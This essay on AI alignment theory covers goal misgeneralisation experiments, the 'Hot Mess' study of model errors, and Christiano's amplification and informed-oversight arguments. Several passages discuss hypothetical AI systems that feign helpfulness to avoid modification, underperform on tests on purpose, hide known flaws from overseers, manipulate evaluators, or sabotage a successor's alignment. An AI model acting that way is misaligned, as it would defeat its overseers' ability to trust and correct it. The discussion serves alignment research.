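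Even so, defining an aim by a system's internal structure could be less arbitrary than relying on an assumption about rationality. A system would have an aim if some part of its computation compared possible outcomes and steered its actions towards the ones it ranked highest. The assistant with only a habit would have no such part. Some trained networks would also lack one, and there might be no answer to what they are trying to do. This fits Christiano's preference for the word "benign" when a system doesn't resemble a goal-seeker. The definition would still need an account of what counts as representing an outcome.

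*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines the two kinds of evidence and describes itself as a first step. It looks beyond behaviour on the grounds that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable. A system with bad aims may find it useful to seem helpful, especially if it expects that developers would otherwise modify it.

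### Changing what the system can do

A developer could also improve the system's abilities and see what stays the same. If someone corrects the fourth assistant's confusion about which ticket is which, it will start booking the more expensive one, while the first assistant will keep saving money.

The test doesn't distinguish the first assistant from the second, which minimises the opposite reward, because both find better bargains when their search improves. But if they act alike at every level of skill, the difference doesn't matter to a developer who wants to predict what a more capable version will do. The third assistant has no search to improve, and it would keep following its old rule if told about a new discount.

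This makes claims about a system's aims testable without requiring a definition of an aim. But the test requires changing the system's ability without changing its aim, and retraining a model at a larger size may change both. Raising the optimisation pressure on a fixed reward is a cleaner version of the test, though the aim the system has learned may still change.

Some researchers measure ability separately instead. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) used subtasks to infer what each model was capable of, then gave it larger tasks that required gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out a plan. If a model did worse than its abilities allowed, as most did, the study counted the shortfall as a lack of goal-directedness. The method measures how fully a model pursues a goal that someone has given it, not whether it has other goals. It would also underestimate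 a model's ability if the model deliberately did badly on the subtasks.

### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

In practice, a system's aims do seem to be separable from its abilities. The CoinRun agents that ignored the coin could still get past the obstacles. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In goal misspecification, by contrast, the reward was wrong to begin with.

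*Institutional AI* (2026) summarises two more results from the same line of work, which dates from 2022. Agents that had always found cheese in the upper-right corner of a maze still went there after experimenters moved the cheese. Other agents learned to collect keys to open chests in levels with twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, they collected every key, although they could use only half.

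The researchers could draw conclusions about the agents' aims from these experiments because they assumed that a skilful agent heads for what it wants. Without that assumption, the coin agent might have wanted the coin and held a fixed false belief that coins are always on the right. Accounts also differ over what the agent learned to seek. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes its goal as reaching the end of the level, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) as going to where the coin used to be. Both goals led to the same behaviour in the training levels.

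*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, where two goals produce the same behaviour on the training data but different behaviour elsewhere. In its example, an agent trained on labels that are always correct may learn to predict either the correct label or what a human engineer would say. These predictions differ only when the engineer is fooled. The paper also formally defines goal misgeneralisation as a case where, in a new setting, the agent's policy is far from optimal for the intended goal but robustly capable for some other goal.

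The definition needs to restrict what counts as "some other goal". If any reward function were allowed, an observer could always choose the one that gives 1 to whatever the agent does, and every blunder would count as skilful pursuit of a goal. The definition distinguishes a wrong aim from a lack of skill only if the other goal is identified independently of the behaviour it is meant to explain.

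*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested for aims separately from competence. The study specified a proxy goal, never used it in training, and checked whether agents that failed at the true goal still did well by the proxy. It also checked that they performed competently in levels where the two goals agree. This method was harder to apply to a task with keys and chests because the proxy goal was hard to define, so the study counted keys instead. No test level had more than three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably collecting them for their own sake.

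Langosco and colleagues distinguished agents that choose bad targets from agents that pursue their targets badly. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accepts this as a sensible description of behaviour, but suggests that the two failures can have a common cause. Its agents choose among possible targets partly by estimating whether they can reach them, and correcting false estimates reduced both failures. Judging whether a target is reachable takes skill, so these agents' aims depend partly on their competence.

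A system can also learn more than one aim. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to seek one object, or one object and then another, then placed them in unfamiliar environments containing two objects and recorded how often they chose each. If an agent chose one object 70 per cent of the time, it could have a mixed aim or a single aim that it pursues unreliably, and we couldn't tell which from the frequency alone.

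### Consistent and random errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examined a similar distinction in language models, asking whether capable systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. The work came from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

They ran the same model on the same task many times and divided its error into two parts:

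error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from run to run. The main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (5,700 questions from MMLU), 500 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, and safety questions, such as whether the model would accept being switched off. Each model answered each question or attempted each repair at least 30 times.

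Their most robust finding was that error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions also take longer, so the researchers split the attempts at each question by their median length. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones but much less consistent in their errors.

Model size had a less regular effect. Hägele and colleagues tested Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the larger models made fewer errors of both kinds. As size increased, the remaining errors became more consistent on easy MMLU questions. On the hardest questions they became slightly less consistent, though this trend was noisy. In a blog post on the work, Hägele and colleagues called the relationship between intelligence and incoherence "inconsistent".

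Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. The researchers took this as evidence that models acquire the right objective before they become dependable optimisers. With o4-mini on GPQA, averaging several answers reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, though an agent that acts in the world often can't repeat an action and average the results.

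They concluded that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a misaligned goal. If so, failures like that of Armstrong's An, which competently pursues r across circumstances, would be unusual.

### What the measure can separate

The critics mostly accepted the measurements but disputed what they show about aims. The blogger RobertM argued in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that bias caused by a lack of ability differs from bias caused by a bad propensity. The smallest networks in the imitation experiment missed the target consistently because they were too weak to follow the path, and nobody would call them misaligned for that reason. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question also makes perfectly consistent errors.

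The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer with probability q and the right answer otherwise. If bias and variance are measured by squared error, as they were for the software repairs, error-incoherence is 1 − q. A model that sabotages its work in exactly the same way in one run out of ten therefore scores 0.9. Most of its error counts as random because the measure depends on how often a mistake recurs, not on whether it serves a purpose.

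One commenter pointed out that the best strategy in poker and in many negotiations involves acting unpredictably, so an excellent player would look incoherent if judged against a single correct move. RobertM added that a deceptive system would look friendly throughout such a test, and that no one could infer its plans from the share of variance in its few remaining errors.

The research team conceded part of this in a reply. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name and agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" instead of "incoherence".

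The best defence came from another commenter, who argued from the theory that abilities generalise further than aims. If a system has a powerful general ability to achieve things but has learned the wrong thing to achieve, it should fail consistently, as the coin agent did. Failures that vary from run to run are then some evidence against the theory. The commenter considered this extremely weak evidence about much more capable systems, which seems right. It concerns how today's models fail when a task is too hard for them, whereas Armstrong's worry is about a system good enough to succeed.

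According to *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, the finding about longer reasoning may reflect the questions rather than the model. In any model, a long chain of reasoning can make more of the answers look plausible than a short one can. Comparing long and short attempts at the same question doesn't remove this effect, because it comes from the question itself.

*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes a way to infer a model's aims from its errors. A model may lose track of a safety instruction during a long task, fail to look for information it needed, or understand the situation and act badly anyway. The post suggests repeating each failed run with the instruction restated just before the harmful step, and then with an explicit chance to ask for more information. Failures that persist after both changes are the most likely to come from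 bad aims. Like the ticket test, this improves one ability at a time to see whether the behaviour changes. The post predicts that few failures will persist but reports no results.

Armstrong's case would be among the errors that remain as models improve, but the study's tasks were not designed to produce it. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what its designers intended. They believed the second part was negligible in their tasks, because everyone wanted a correct answer or a passing test. They expect it to dominate in more capable models if the objective is badly specified, because greater capability removes the other errors but not this one. The contentment maximiser at level 4 has no variance and follows its objective perfectly, so all of its error comes from the difference between that objective and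 what its designers intended.

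## Does the induction behind amplification go through?

Christiano's induction relies on two lemmas. Under the Oversight Lemma, a learner trained by an aligned overseer is also aligned. Under the Bootstrapping Lemma, so is the slower, stronger system that developers build out of an aligned learner. If either lemma fails in any round, the induction gives no reason to believe that the last learner is aligned. Armstrong describes a scenario in which every agent faithfully pursues a reward r that stops matching human happiness in strange circumstances. Which lemma fails in this scenario depends on what "aligned" means.

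### Which lemma Armstrong's case breaks

If alignment is judged by results, as in the 2016 definition, Armstrong's case is a counterexample to the Bootstrapping Lemma. In the example of the five public measures, the failure began when the developers amplified A3 into B3, which gave the drug the highest score. The Oversight Lemma still holds, because it guarantees a good learner only when the overseer is good.

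If alignment means trying to do what people want, the failure comes much earlier, in the first round. A1 learned to raise contentment scores for their own sake, although the human who trained it wanted people to be happy. The Oversight Lemma therefore fails, because a well-motivated overseer has produced a badly motivated learner. The amplification step isn't at fault, since it only gives B1 the aim that A1 already had.

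If the learners instead want to help but mistake r for what people want, both lemmas hold, even though the last learner may drug everyone by accident.

| What "aligned" means | What the learners are after | Lemma that breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Results as good as a well-meaning system's | Contentment scores | Bootstrapping, when A3 becomes B3 |
| Trying to do what people want | Contentment scores | Oversight, when the human trains A1 |
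| Trying to do what people want | People's good, with r as a mistaken guide | Neither |

A developer who judges an AI system by its results would therefore look for problems in the amplification steps, while one who cares about its motives would start with the first training run.

### Falling back on the original

Christiano's argument for the Bootstrapping Lemma starts from the fact that Bn contains An. Bn can always pass the question to An and return An's answer, so having more time and memory need not make Bn worse than An. If they lead to a better answer, Bn can use it.

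The lemma also requires Bn to be more capable than An. If Bn sometimes departs from An's answer, it has to recognise when its longer deliberation has improved on that answer. B3 could consult A3, and A3 would recommend the cure. But by the only standard B3 has, the drug scores 50 and the cure scores 7, so B3 has no reason to take the advice.

Falling back on a familiar answer is more useful if An is trying to help, because the amplified system then has a reason to do so when its reasoning reaches a conclusion people might object to. It still has to notice when this happens, which is difficult if the system consists of many copies of An and none of them can see the whole.

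### Good clerks in a bad bureaucracy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made this his main objection in 2018. Christiano had described a large amplified system to him as people who live for a single day and pass messages to one another, with nobody having an overall picture. Yudkowsky called it a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows written rules for handling symbols, and the room as a whole gives fluent replies in Chinese. Yudkowsky pointed out that the person can't use the room to order the food they like, because they don't know what the symbols mean. He thought the people in Christiano's system would likewise be unable to pass their good intentions on to the system as a whole.

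He imagined training kind, moral people to operate a Turing machine, a simple device that can carry out any computation one symbol at a time. Their goodness doesn't make the program it runs good. Letting them write a different symbol when their conscience demands it doesn't help, because they can't tell what any symbol is for.

Yudkowsky also asked Christiano how workers who know only arithmetic, and who can learn algebra within a day but are then terminated, could invent Hessian-free optimisation. Nobody can grasp this method of training neural networks well enough to use it without understanding calculus, which no single worker has time to learn. Yudkowsky could see how the group might succeed by mechanically running a program that understood calculus, but then the workers' values would have no influence on the result.

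Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system made of aligned neurons is aligned. He thought misalignment came from particular optimisation pressures in a system. His plan was to build weak agents that do no problematic optimisation internally, combine them in a way that adds capability without adding such optimisation, and repeat. He agreed that a group of aligned agents could still carry out unaligned optimisation together, and that "then we're back to square one".

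This reply changes the lemma. The original says that if An is aligned, so is Bn. The amended version also requires that the method of combining the copies adds no harmful search, and someone would have to establish this for every round. Suppose an amplified system generated thousands of plans and kept the one its members liked best. Even if every member meant well, the procedure would favour the plans that its members found most persuasive. Yudkowsky described a similar case in which a group of one-day workers with an IQ of 90 gives approval scores to a much smarter system. He expected the system to learn to manipulate the workers.

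The two men disagreed about how much a system can achieve without that kind of search. Christiano called this a disagreement about "the decomposability of cognitive work", meaning whether people can break hard thinking into small pieces that remain understandable. He expected that even people with only a short time to think would eventually converge on good enough answers. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that his one-day workers would ever invent fire or the wheel. Christiano wanted to find simple tasks for which he and Yudkowsky predicted different results, and then run the experiment.

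He also offered a comparison with Go, in which a neural network's moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. Developers train a second network to jump straight to the state the first one reaches after 100 steps, let the second network run for longer, and repeat the process. The hope is that play keeps improving because the original network was trying to win. But if the original network's play stops improving after a while, its successors' play will too, because no outside signal shows whether a network's latest assessment is better than its previous one. Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting a human think for an arbitrarily long time, but he didn't see this as a strong objection, given how far he thought a human could get.

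Yudkowsky accepted that the size of the parts matters. He thought a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano could do "nice things", though it might still go wrong as a civilisation. But Christiano's learners had to take few resources to train, which at the time meant limiting each simulated person to about a day's work, and some might be less capable than an average human.

The issue came up again in 2025, when a researcher suggested that simulations of a person working for three months could together produce what one simulation would produce in six. A critic answered that many computations can't be sped up much by running their parts in parallel unless exponentially many workers are available. If the simulations worked one after another, each could pass only a limited amount of information to the next. Cutting the work into steps as simple as a logic gate would avoid both limits,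 but then no worker would understand anything. Smaller pieces make the scheme more general but the workers' good character less relevant. The researcher conceded that the scheme was probably far from the best one, and said he had used it only to illustrate how safety might survive a series of handovers.

### What the proofs about combined systems cover

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Some capabilities combine to produce new ones, so two agents may each be unable to reach a forbidden capability and yet reach it together. The smallest case needs only three capabilities. For example, if one assistant can read customers' bank details and another can send messages outside the company, together they can leak the details. A diagram that connects capabilities only in pairs would miss the danger, because neither ability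 leads to a leak by itself. *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026) applies the theorem to customer-service systems, where companies usually test and restrict each agent separately.

"Safe" in this theorem means "unable to do the forbidden thing". Amplification is meant to add abilities, so the developers of ALBA should expect to lose this kind of safety in every round. The theorem refutes any argument that B1 is harmless because A1 was too weak to do harm. It doesn't refute the Bootstrapping Lemma, which relies on An having good aims or producing good results. Two well-meaning assistants could have both abilities and never leak anything.

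Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a similar conclusion about groups of agents. They also show that when a language model can operate a general-purpose computer, no algorithm can predict in every case whether the model will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one. If the agent's context and running time are bounded, a correct algorithm exists, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for solving such problems.

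These results concern every possible agent, including ones designed to be hard to analyse. A developer only has to understand the agents they build, and could choose designs that are easier to reason about. The results do rule out a general checker that could confirm, for each Bn whatever its structure, that combining the copies had added nothing dangerous.

### What the overseer doesn't notice

Christiano has given a simplified account of how supervision should produce a well-motivated learner. It fits the Oversight Lemma and has four steps:

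1. AI supervisors evaluate a random sample of the learner's decisions.
2. They evaluate well enough that any action the learner knows people would dislike on reflection would predictably get a low reward.
3. As far as the learner can tell, the rewards therefore rank actions by how good they are.
4. Training therefore selects a learner that is trying to produce good actions.

He thinks supervision could fail in two main ways, and one is that the evaluations aren't good enough. The learner picks whichever action its overseer rates highest, and this action may have a flaw that only the learner has noticed. Suppose it drafts two plans for a city's water supply, and the overseer rates them 8 and 7. While drafting the higher-rated plan, the learner realised that one of the pipes would poison a district, but this isn't obvious from the finished document. If the learner cares only about its rating,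 it submits that plan.

Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the condition for avoiding this. A strong agent B wants to maximise some value U and rewards a weaker agent A for its output y according to an estimate, B(y). From A's point of view, maximising the reward is equivalent to maximising U if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which roughly means that A cannot predict the direction of B's mistakes. In the water example A can predict it, because A knows that the first plan is worth much less than 8.

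B can fail this condition even if it is smarter than A, because A knows how it produced the output and B may see only the result. Yudkowsky's example is a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. A tester can run it and count the moves, but the program might also use the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals. Checking that a program solves the cube is much easier than checking that it was designed to do that and nothing else.

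Christiano hoped to close the gap in two ways. The overseer would be smarter than the learner, which the capacity limit is meant to ensure, and it would have some access to the learner's thinking. He suggested, for instance, that a system that explains the learner's decisions could share the learner's internal parameters, which would give it access to whatever the learner had noticed about the pipe. He called this informed oversight. He also wanted a separate way to find situations where a learner was especially likely to behave badly. He told Yudkowsky that both problems were hard, and that if someone convinced him either was impossible, he would largely accept that his approach was doomed.

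Seeing the learner's thoughts, as he hopes will be possible, works best against a learner that is planning to deceive its overseer, because there is a plan to find. One reader pointed out that training might exploit the overseer's flaws without the learner planning anything. Suppose a learner thinks about some unrelated topic in a way that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's evaluation and earn a high reward. Training then makes that way of thinking more common, but an overseer who inspected the learner's thoughts would find nothing suspicious.

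The other main failure Christiano lists could happen even with perfect evaluations. A learner might earn high rewards only because this helps it reach some later goal of its own. Under a definition of alignment based on results, such a learner could pass the test as long as it kept behaving well, but under one based on motives, the Oversight Lemma has already failed.

### How small failures add up

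In the argument so far, each system is either aligned or not. In October 2016, Christiano considered agents that usually, but not always, behave well. He modelled such an agent as following a benign policy with probability 1 − ε and a hostile one with probability ε.

A textbook from CeSIA, the French centre for AI safety, shows that if each decision goes wrong 1 per cent of the time and a larger decision depends on ten of them, the larger one goes wrong 9.6 per cent of the time. The table below continues the calculation through several rounds of amplification. It assumes that every decision combines ten decisions from the level below, that failures are independent, that one failure makes the larger decision fail, and that distillation neither adds nor removes failures.

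| Rounds of amplification | Failure rate, starting at 1 in 100 | Failure rate, starting at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 1 | 9.6% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 3 | Over 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 6 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Starting with a much more reliable agent allows only a few more rounds of amplification. Christiano proposed a remedy he called reliability amplification, in which three copies of the agent discuss each decision and propose actions, and one of the proposals with the most approval is chosen at random. In the best case, two good copies always recognise each other's proposals as sound and outvote a bad one. The decision then fails only if at least two copies are bad, which has a probability of 3ε² − 2ε³. This reduces a failure rate of 1 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. Combining ten such decisions raises it to about 0.3 per cent, still below 1 per cent, and another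 round of voting and combining reduces it to about 0.03 per cent. On these assumptions, errors shrink from round to round if the first agent fails less than about 3.5 per cent of the time, and grow if it fails more often.

Voting reduces capability, because copies that spend time arguing have less time to think. Christiano therefore needed amplification to add more capability than voting removed, once there was enough voting to cancel the extra errors. Suppose a round of amplification adds 3 units of capability and makes errors ten times as common, while a round of voting removes 2 units and makes errors a hundred times rarer. Two rounds of amplification and one of voting then add 4 units and leave the error rate unchanged. If voting instead removed 4 units and made errors only ten times rarer, each round of amplification would need its own round of voting, and each pair would lose 1 unit.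 Christiano thought it plausible, but by no means certain, that the gain would outweigh the loss. He added the voting procedure to his code for ALBA, and moved the issue from his list of things that would fail to his list of things that needed improvement.

The best case also assumes that good copies can agree. If an agent chooses at random from 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies with good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, voting can't reduce the failure rate below 1 per cent. Sequential decisions are harder still, because the chosen action may belong to a long plan that only one copy understands. And if the bad copy is much smarter than the others, it may win the argument.

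The independence assumption is the most doubtful, because copies of the same trained model tend to fail on the same questions. If a model gets a certain question wrong 90 per cent of the time, a majority of three copies will get it wrong about 97 per cent of the time, so voting makes the error more likely. A reader raised this point about Christiano's proposal and concluded that the proposal must be meant for failures that don't depend on the question. Armstrong's case is not that kind of failure, because every copy of the agent accepts r and so all three vote for the drug.

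ALBA has some built-in protection against overseer failures when it trains by rewards. Christiano noted that if an overseer fails 1 per cent of the time, the expected reward for an action changes by only about 0.01, and a learner should still avoid anything very bad. This works if the failures are random, but not if the learner can find the particular actions that make the overseer fail.

### Inputs that corrupt an agent

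People sometimes make surprisingly bad judgments when they face threats, tricks or unusually persuasive arguments, and a system trained to imitate them or win their approval may have the same weakness. Christiano proposed measuring an agent's security by how hard it is to find an input on which it behaves unacceptably. If finding such an input is exponentially hard, nobody is likely to come across one in practice.

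Such inputs lower an agent's effective capacity. Suppose an overseer is as good as any well-meaning system of capacity 4, except that it approves every proposal containing a certain sentence. It can safely supervise learners too weak to discover the sentence. If a learner of capacity 2 can discover it, the Oversight Lemma supports using this overseer only for learners below capacity 2. The developers could protect the overseer by letting it read only very short messages, but this would make it less able to supervise complicated work.

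Christiano hoped that security amplification, in which each copy of the agent sees only a small piece of the input, would give developers the protection without the loss. He imagined an agent that fails whenever it reads the words "not playing solitaire". A separate copy could look at each word, while others worked with descriptions of what the words meant and how they fitted together. The copies could also vary their own wording at random, so that an attacker couldn't easily make them produce the phrase and would have to design a whole situation likely to lead them to it.

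A misleading argument is harder to defuse, because somebody has to judge it. The copies could check each step separately, then decide whether the results justified the conclusion. But an argument might remain convincing at every level of scrutiny and still be wrong. Christiano recognised that repeating the process would never remove such an argument. He found it hard to think of a plausible example, and wasn't sure on what grounds anyone could call such an argument unreasonable.

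He later added a note saying that the general approach still seemed plausible but that dividing up the input couldn't work by itself. The method also addresses only weaknesses that come from the original human. Training introduces new ones in each round, which the developers would have to deal with separately.

### Each model aligning the next

Developers now have systems capable enough to help with alignment research, and a simpler version of the argument has returned. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that current methods will probably suffice, partly because an aligned model can help supervise and align a slightly stronger one. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he left a job in AI safety because he saw "no point" in more speculative work on the problem.

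Garriga-Alonso developed the argument in a 2025 exchange with Anthropic's Hubinger, who had published *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Garriga-Alonso compared it to an induction, with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus as the aligned first case. He noted that the next model is less capable than its supervisor for most of its training, so the supervisor can instil good values early. He also cited an oversight experiment in which people with AI help supervised a stronger model. Other commenters thought the experiment succeeded because humans and AI systems had different strengths at the time, an advantage that might not last.

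Hubinger agreed that this was the main hope and had a reasonable chance of working. He thought most current models were fairly well aligned, but he expected capabilities to grow exponentially, so the gap between each model and the successor it had to supervise would keep widening. He also worried about sabotage. If people use a misaligned model to design its successor, it can align the successor with its own goals, even if it can't take over the world itself, and leave the rest to later models. The tendency of motives to persist from one system to the next helps Christiano's argument when the motives are good, but in this case it would preserve bad ones.

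Another participant questioned whether the gap between models was really growing. An exponential curve is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and scores based on how often one model beats another had risen fairly steadily. The participant also considered METR's measurements of how long a task AI systems can complete half the time. If that length doubled, and someone could split the longer task into two halves, the old model would complete both halves about a quarter of the time, while the new model would complete the whole task half the time. That looked to the participant like a step of constant size. Hubinger answered that people can't always split a task this way, particularly when the task is overseeing something smarter than oneself. Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same disagreement in 2018.

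Vaniver, a commenter in a related discussion, pointed out that even a small risk at each handover adds up. If alignment has a 98 per cent chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving ten is about 82 per cent. The result changes a great deal if the risk isn't constant:

| Risk of losing alignment at each handover | Chance that alignment survives ten handovers |
|---|---|
| 2% every time | 82% |
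| 2% at first, then half as much each time | 96% |
| 2% at first, then half as much again each time | 4% |

Garriga-Alonso's view is close to the row with falling risk, since he expects roughly aligned models to make the next round easier. He accepted that it would count against his view if values drifted from one model to the next, or if models that seemed aligned could give false research results without leaving a trace in their reasoning. Hubinger's concerns point towards the row with rising risk. Nobody has measured the rate. The table also treats a loss of alignment as permanent, although people might notice it and start again from an earlier model.

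Vaniver doubted the first step too, because a system that isn't yet dangerous may not be aligned. He also thought optimists relied on two incompatible pictures of alignment. If alignment has a simple core, a system that has it might keep it as it becomes more capable, but someone has to find the core first. If alignment consists of handling thousands of awkward cases correctly, developers can work through them gradually, but an assistant that books flights well has learned little that would help it supervise an engineering project on the scale of a solar system.

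Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book that an AI capable of solving the alignment problem would itself be too dangerous to trust. A human-level system couldn't solve it, they wrote, and people shouldn't build one that surpasses humanity's geniuses until they have solved it. The reviewer whom Vaniver was answering replied that the first system only has to do research projects lasting about a year, which people could still check reasonably well. It would then build a slightly better successor, and oversight effort would grow with the systems' abilities. If more intelligence was needed, thousands of copies could work together. The reviewer asked why copies of a trustworthy researcher would suddenly want to take over.

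That question assumes the first researcher is trustworthy and its copies remain so in a group, which is the Bootstrapping Lemma again. The case for the lemma is stronger here than in Christiano's original scheme, because each copy understands a year's work rather than a fragment of a task. But a commenter argued that a system able to do a year of valuable research would probably be a general reasoner, and could ask itself why it was doing the work and what it would do with more power. Its behaviour on shorter tasks might not reveal its answers.

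Another contributor to the debate expected the chain to break at a model that could build its successor but not align it, because success at building is easier to verify than success at aligning. Someone can ask a supposed superintelligence to earn a trillion dollars and see whether it does, but a system that is deceiving people may look just like one that isn't. More effort on alignment research doesn't help much if nobody can tell which research is good. The contributor suggested looking for a property that is stronger than alignment but easier to check.

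In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith is more hopeful about empirical alignment research, which he thinks people should be able to evaluate fairly well because much of it resembles ordinary science. He worries more about conceptual research, because people evaluate it mainly by thinking about it. Once a system can reach options like the drug, it is at least partly a conceptual question whether the reward still means what its designers intended. Developers' checks may therefore be least reliable at the step where Armstrong's case goes wrong.

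## What later amplification theory puts in place of the notion

Both lemmas in Christiano's induction depend on the phrase "aligned at capacity c", which he never managed to define cleanly. By October 2016, eight months after proposing ALBA, he was describing amplification without it. He instead ranked policies by how happy people would be with them, and in 2019 he compared what an overseer knows with what the learner knows. Researchers who study debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge, have since replaced capacity with a limit on computing steps, which allows them to prove theorems.

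### Better policies instead of good ones

Christiano thought that what people want from a powerful AI system would be too complicated to state precisely, so he proposed defining a way to improve a policy instead. Amplification turns a policy A, which might answer in a second, into a better policy A⁺, which may take a day.

Suppose A doesn't know whether table salt or sugar is more soluble in water. A person can ask A how much of each dissolves in a litre. A answers 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar, and the person reports that sugar is about six times as soluble. Together they have answered a question that A couldn't answer alone.

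In this scheme, A ⪰ B means we are at least as happy with A as with B "in any situation that we think might arise in practice". The definition mentions neither alignment nor capacity, so a policy can rank higher because it has more knowledge or because it treats people better. When one policy has more knowledge and another treats people better, it is possible that neither ranks above the other.

Developers can run only some policies efficiently, for example those that fit in a ten-layer neural network. A policy C of this kind is reachable from A if it is no better than the amplification of A (A⁺ ⪰ C), or if a chain of such policies leads from A to C, with each one no better than the amplification of the one before. Ideally, Christiano wanted every policy in the class to be reachable from a policy that does nothing.

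The chain takes over the role of the Bootstrapping Lemma and seems to need less. It has to be shown only that people would be at least as happy with the amplified policy as with the next policy in the chain, not that a property called alignment survives each round. But a reader noticed that a policy's rank doesn't determine how well it will amplify, since the worse of two policies may be the better one after amplification. In the example of the five public measures, the contentment maximiser and a well-meaning system make the same choices at capacity 3. If nobody thinks that a question about the drug might arise, the two rank equally, yet after amplification the maximiser favours the drug and the well-meaning system rejects it. Armstrong's objection therefore applies to the ordering too.

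### What amplification can't reach

An obstruction is a division of the policies into a lower part and an upper part, such that no amount of amplification turns a lower policy into one at least as good as any upper policy. Christiano gave an example in which a person's brain stores a random function. The person listens to a sequence of zeros and ones, one digit per second, and then replies with a single digit. The replies follow no pattern, so the only way to learn the reply to a sequence is to read that sequence to the person.

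If a round of amplification lasts a day, the person can hear at most 86,400 digits, one per second. Let the lower part contain every policy that someone could carry out by looking up the replies to sequences of up to that length. Amplifying one of these policies adds no replies to longer sequences, because the copies have none and the person runs out of time before hearing a whole sequence. Splitting a long sequence among several copies doesn't help either, because the reply to the whole is unrelated to the replies to its pieces. The developers therefore never reach a policy that includes the reply to a particular sequence of 86,401 digits, however many rounds they run.

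How much this matters depends on what the function stores. If the replies are meaningless, other random digits would work just as well. If they encode details of the person's values, Christiano thought a system could manage without them for a while. It could still rely on the facts that people want to avoid terrible outcomes, stay in control, and keep their AI from falling behind its competitors. The worst case is a function that encodes how to act effectively, for example by making accurate predictions, because a system without it could lose out to one that has it.

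Christiano then asked whether we can sensibly define good behaviour for policies that amplification can't reach. We can for the random function, because a good policy gives the reply that the person would have given with more time. We also can for another of his examples, in which people who have never learned calculus must write a textbook on general relativity, each working for one day. They may never manage it, but physicists can recognise a good textbook. In both cases the obstruction limits what amplification can produce, but we can still define a good policy.

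The drug may be different, because if Armstrong is right that human values don't settle some entirely new kinds of outcome, more time wouldn't produce an answer. One reader also thought Christiano's question was circular, because dividing policies into a lower and an upper part requires already knowing which are better. Where our preferences don't settle a comparison, "A⁺ ⪰ C" is neither true nor false, so the ordering fails in the same cases as the 2016 definition.

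Christiano thought amplification should be easier than alignment in general, because developers start from a slightly weaker policy and can spend a day improving a decision that took a second. One reader doubted that the weaker policy helped much, since anyone who could efficiently improve an arbitrary policy could start with a random neural network and improve it repeatedly. The reader saw more promise in the extra time. Christiano acknowledged that the amplification problem might "effectively be a restatement of the original problem".

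### An overseer that knows what the learner knows

The weak point in the Oversight Lemma was that a learner might notice a flaw in its own work that its overseer misses. In 2019 Christiano tried to state exactly what an overseer would have to know to prevent this. Roughly, an overseer is universal if it knows everything any sufficiently simple computation knows.

We find out what the overseer A believes by asking it. The computation C that it oversees may not answer questions, or may answer dishonestly, so Christiano allowed every reasonable way of attributing beliefs to C. For example, we might watch a chess program's moves, assume it is trying to win, and infer that it believes a certain line of play is good for Black. If a program outputs 1 for a number and would have output 0 if the number were composite, we might say that it knows the number is prime. A has to compete with all of these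 attributed beliefs.

Christiano couldn't require A to be more accurate on every question, because even learning a true fact can push some estimates in the wrong direction. He defined the comparison from the standpoint of an observer instead. Let E be the observer's expectations and E_A the overseer's. Then A dominates C if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple piece of information Φ about what A and C believe,

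E[X | Φ] = E[E_A[X] | Φ].

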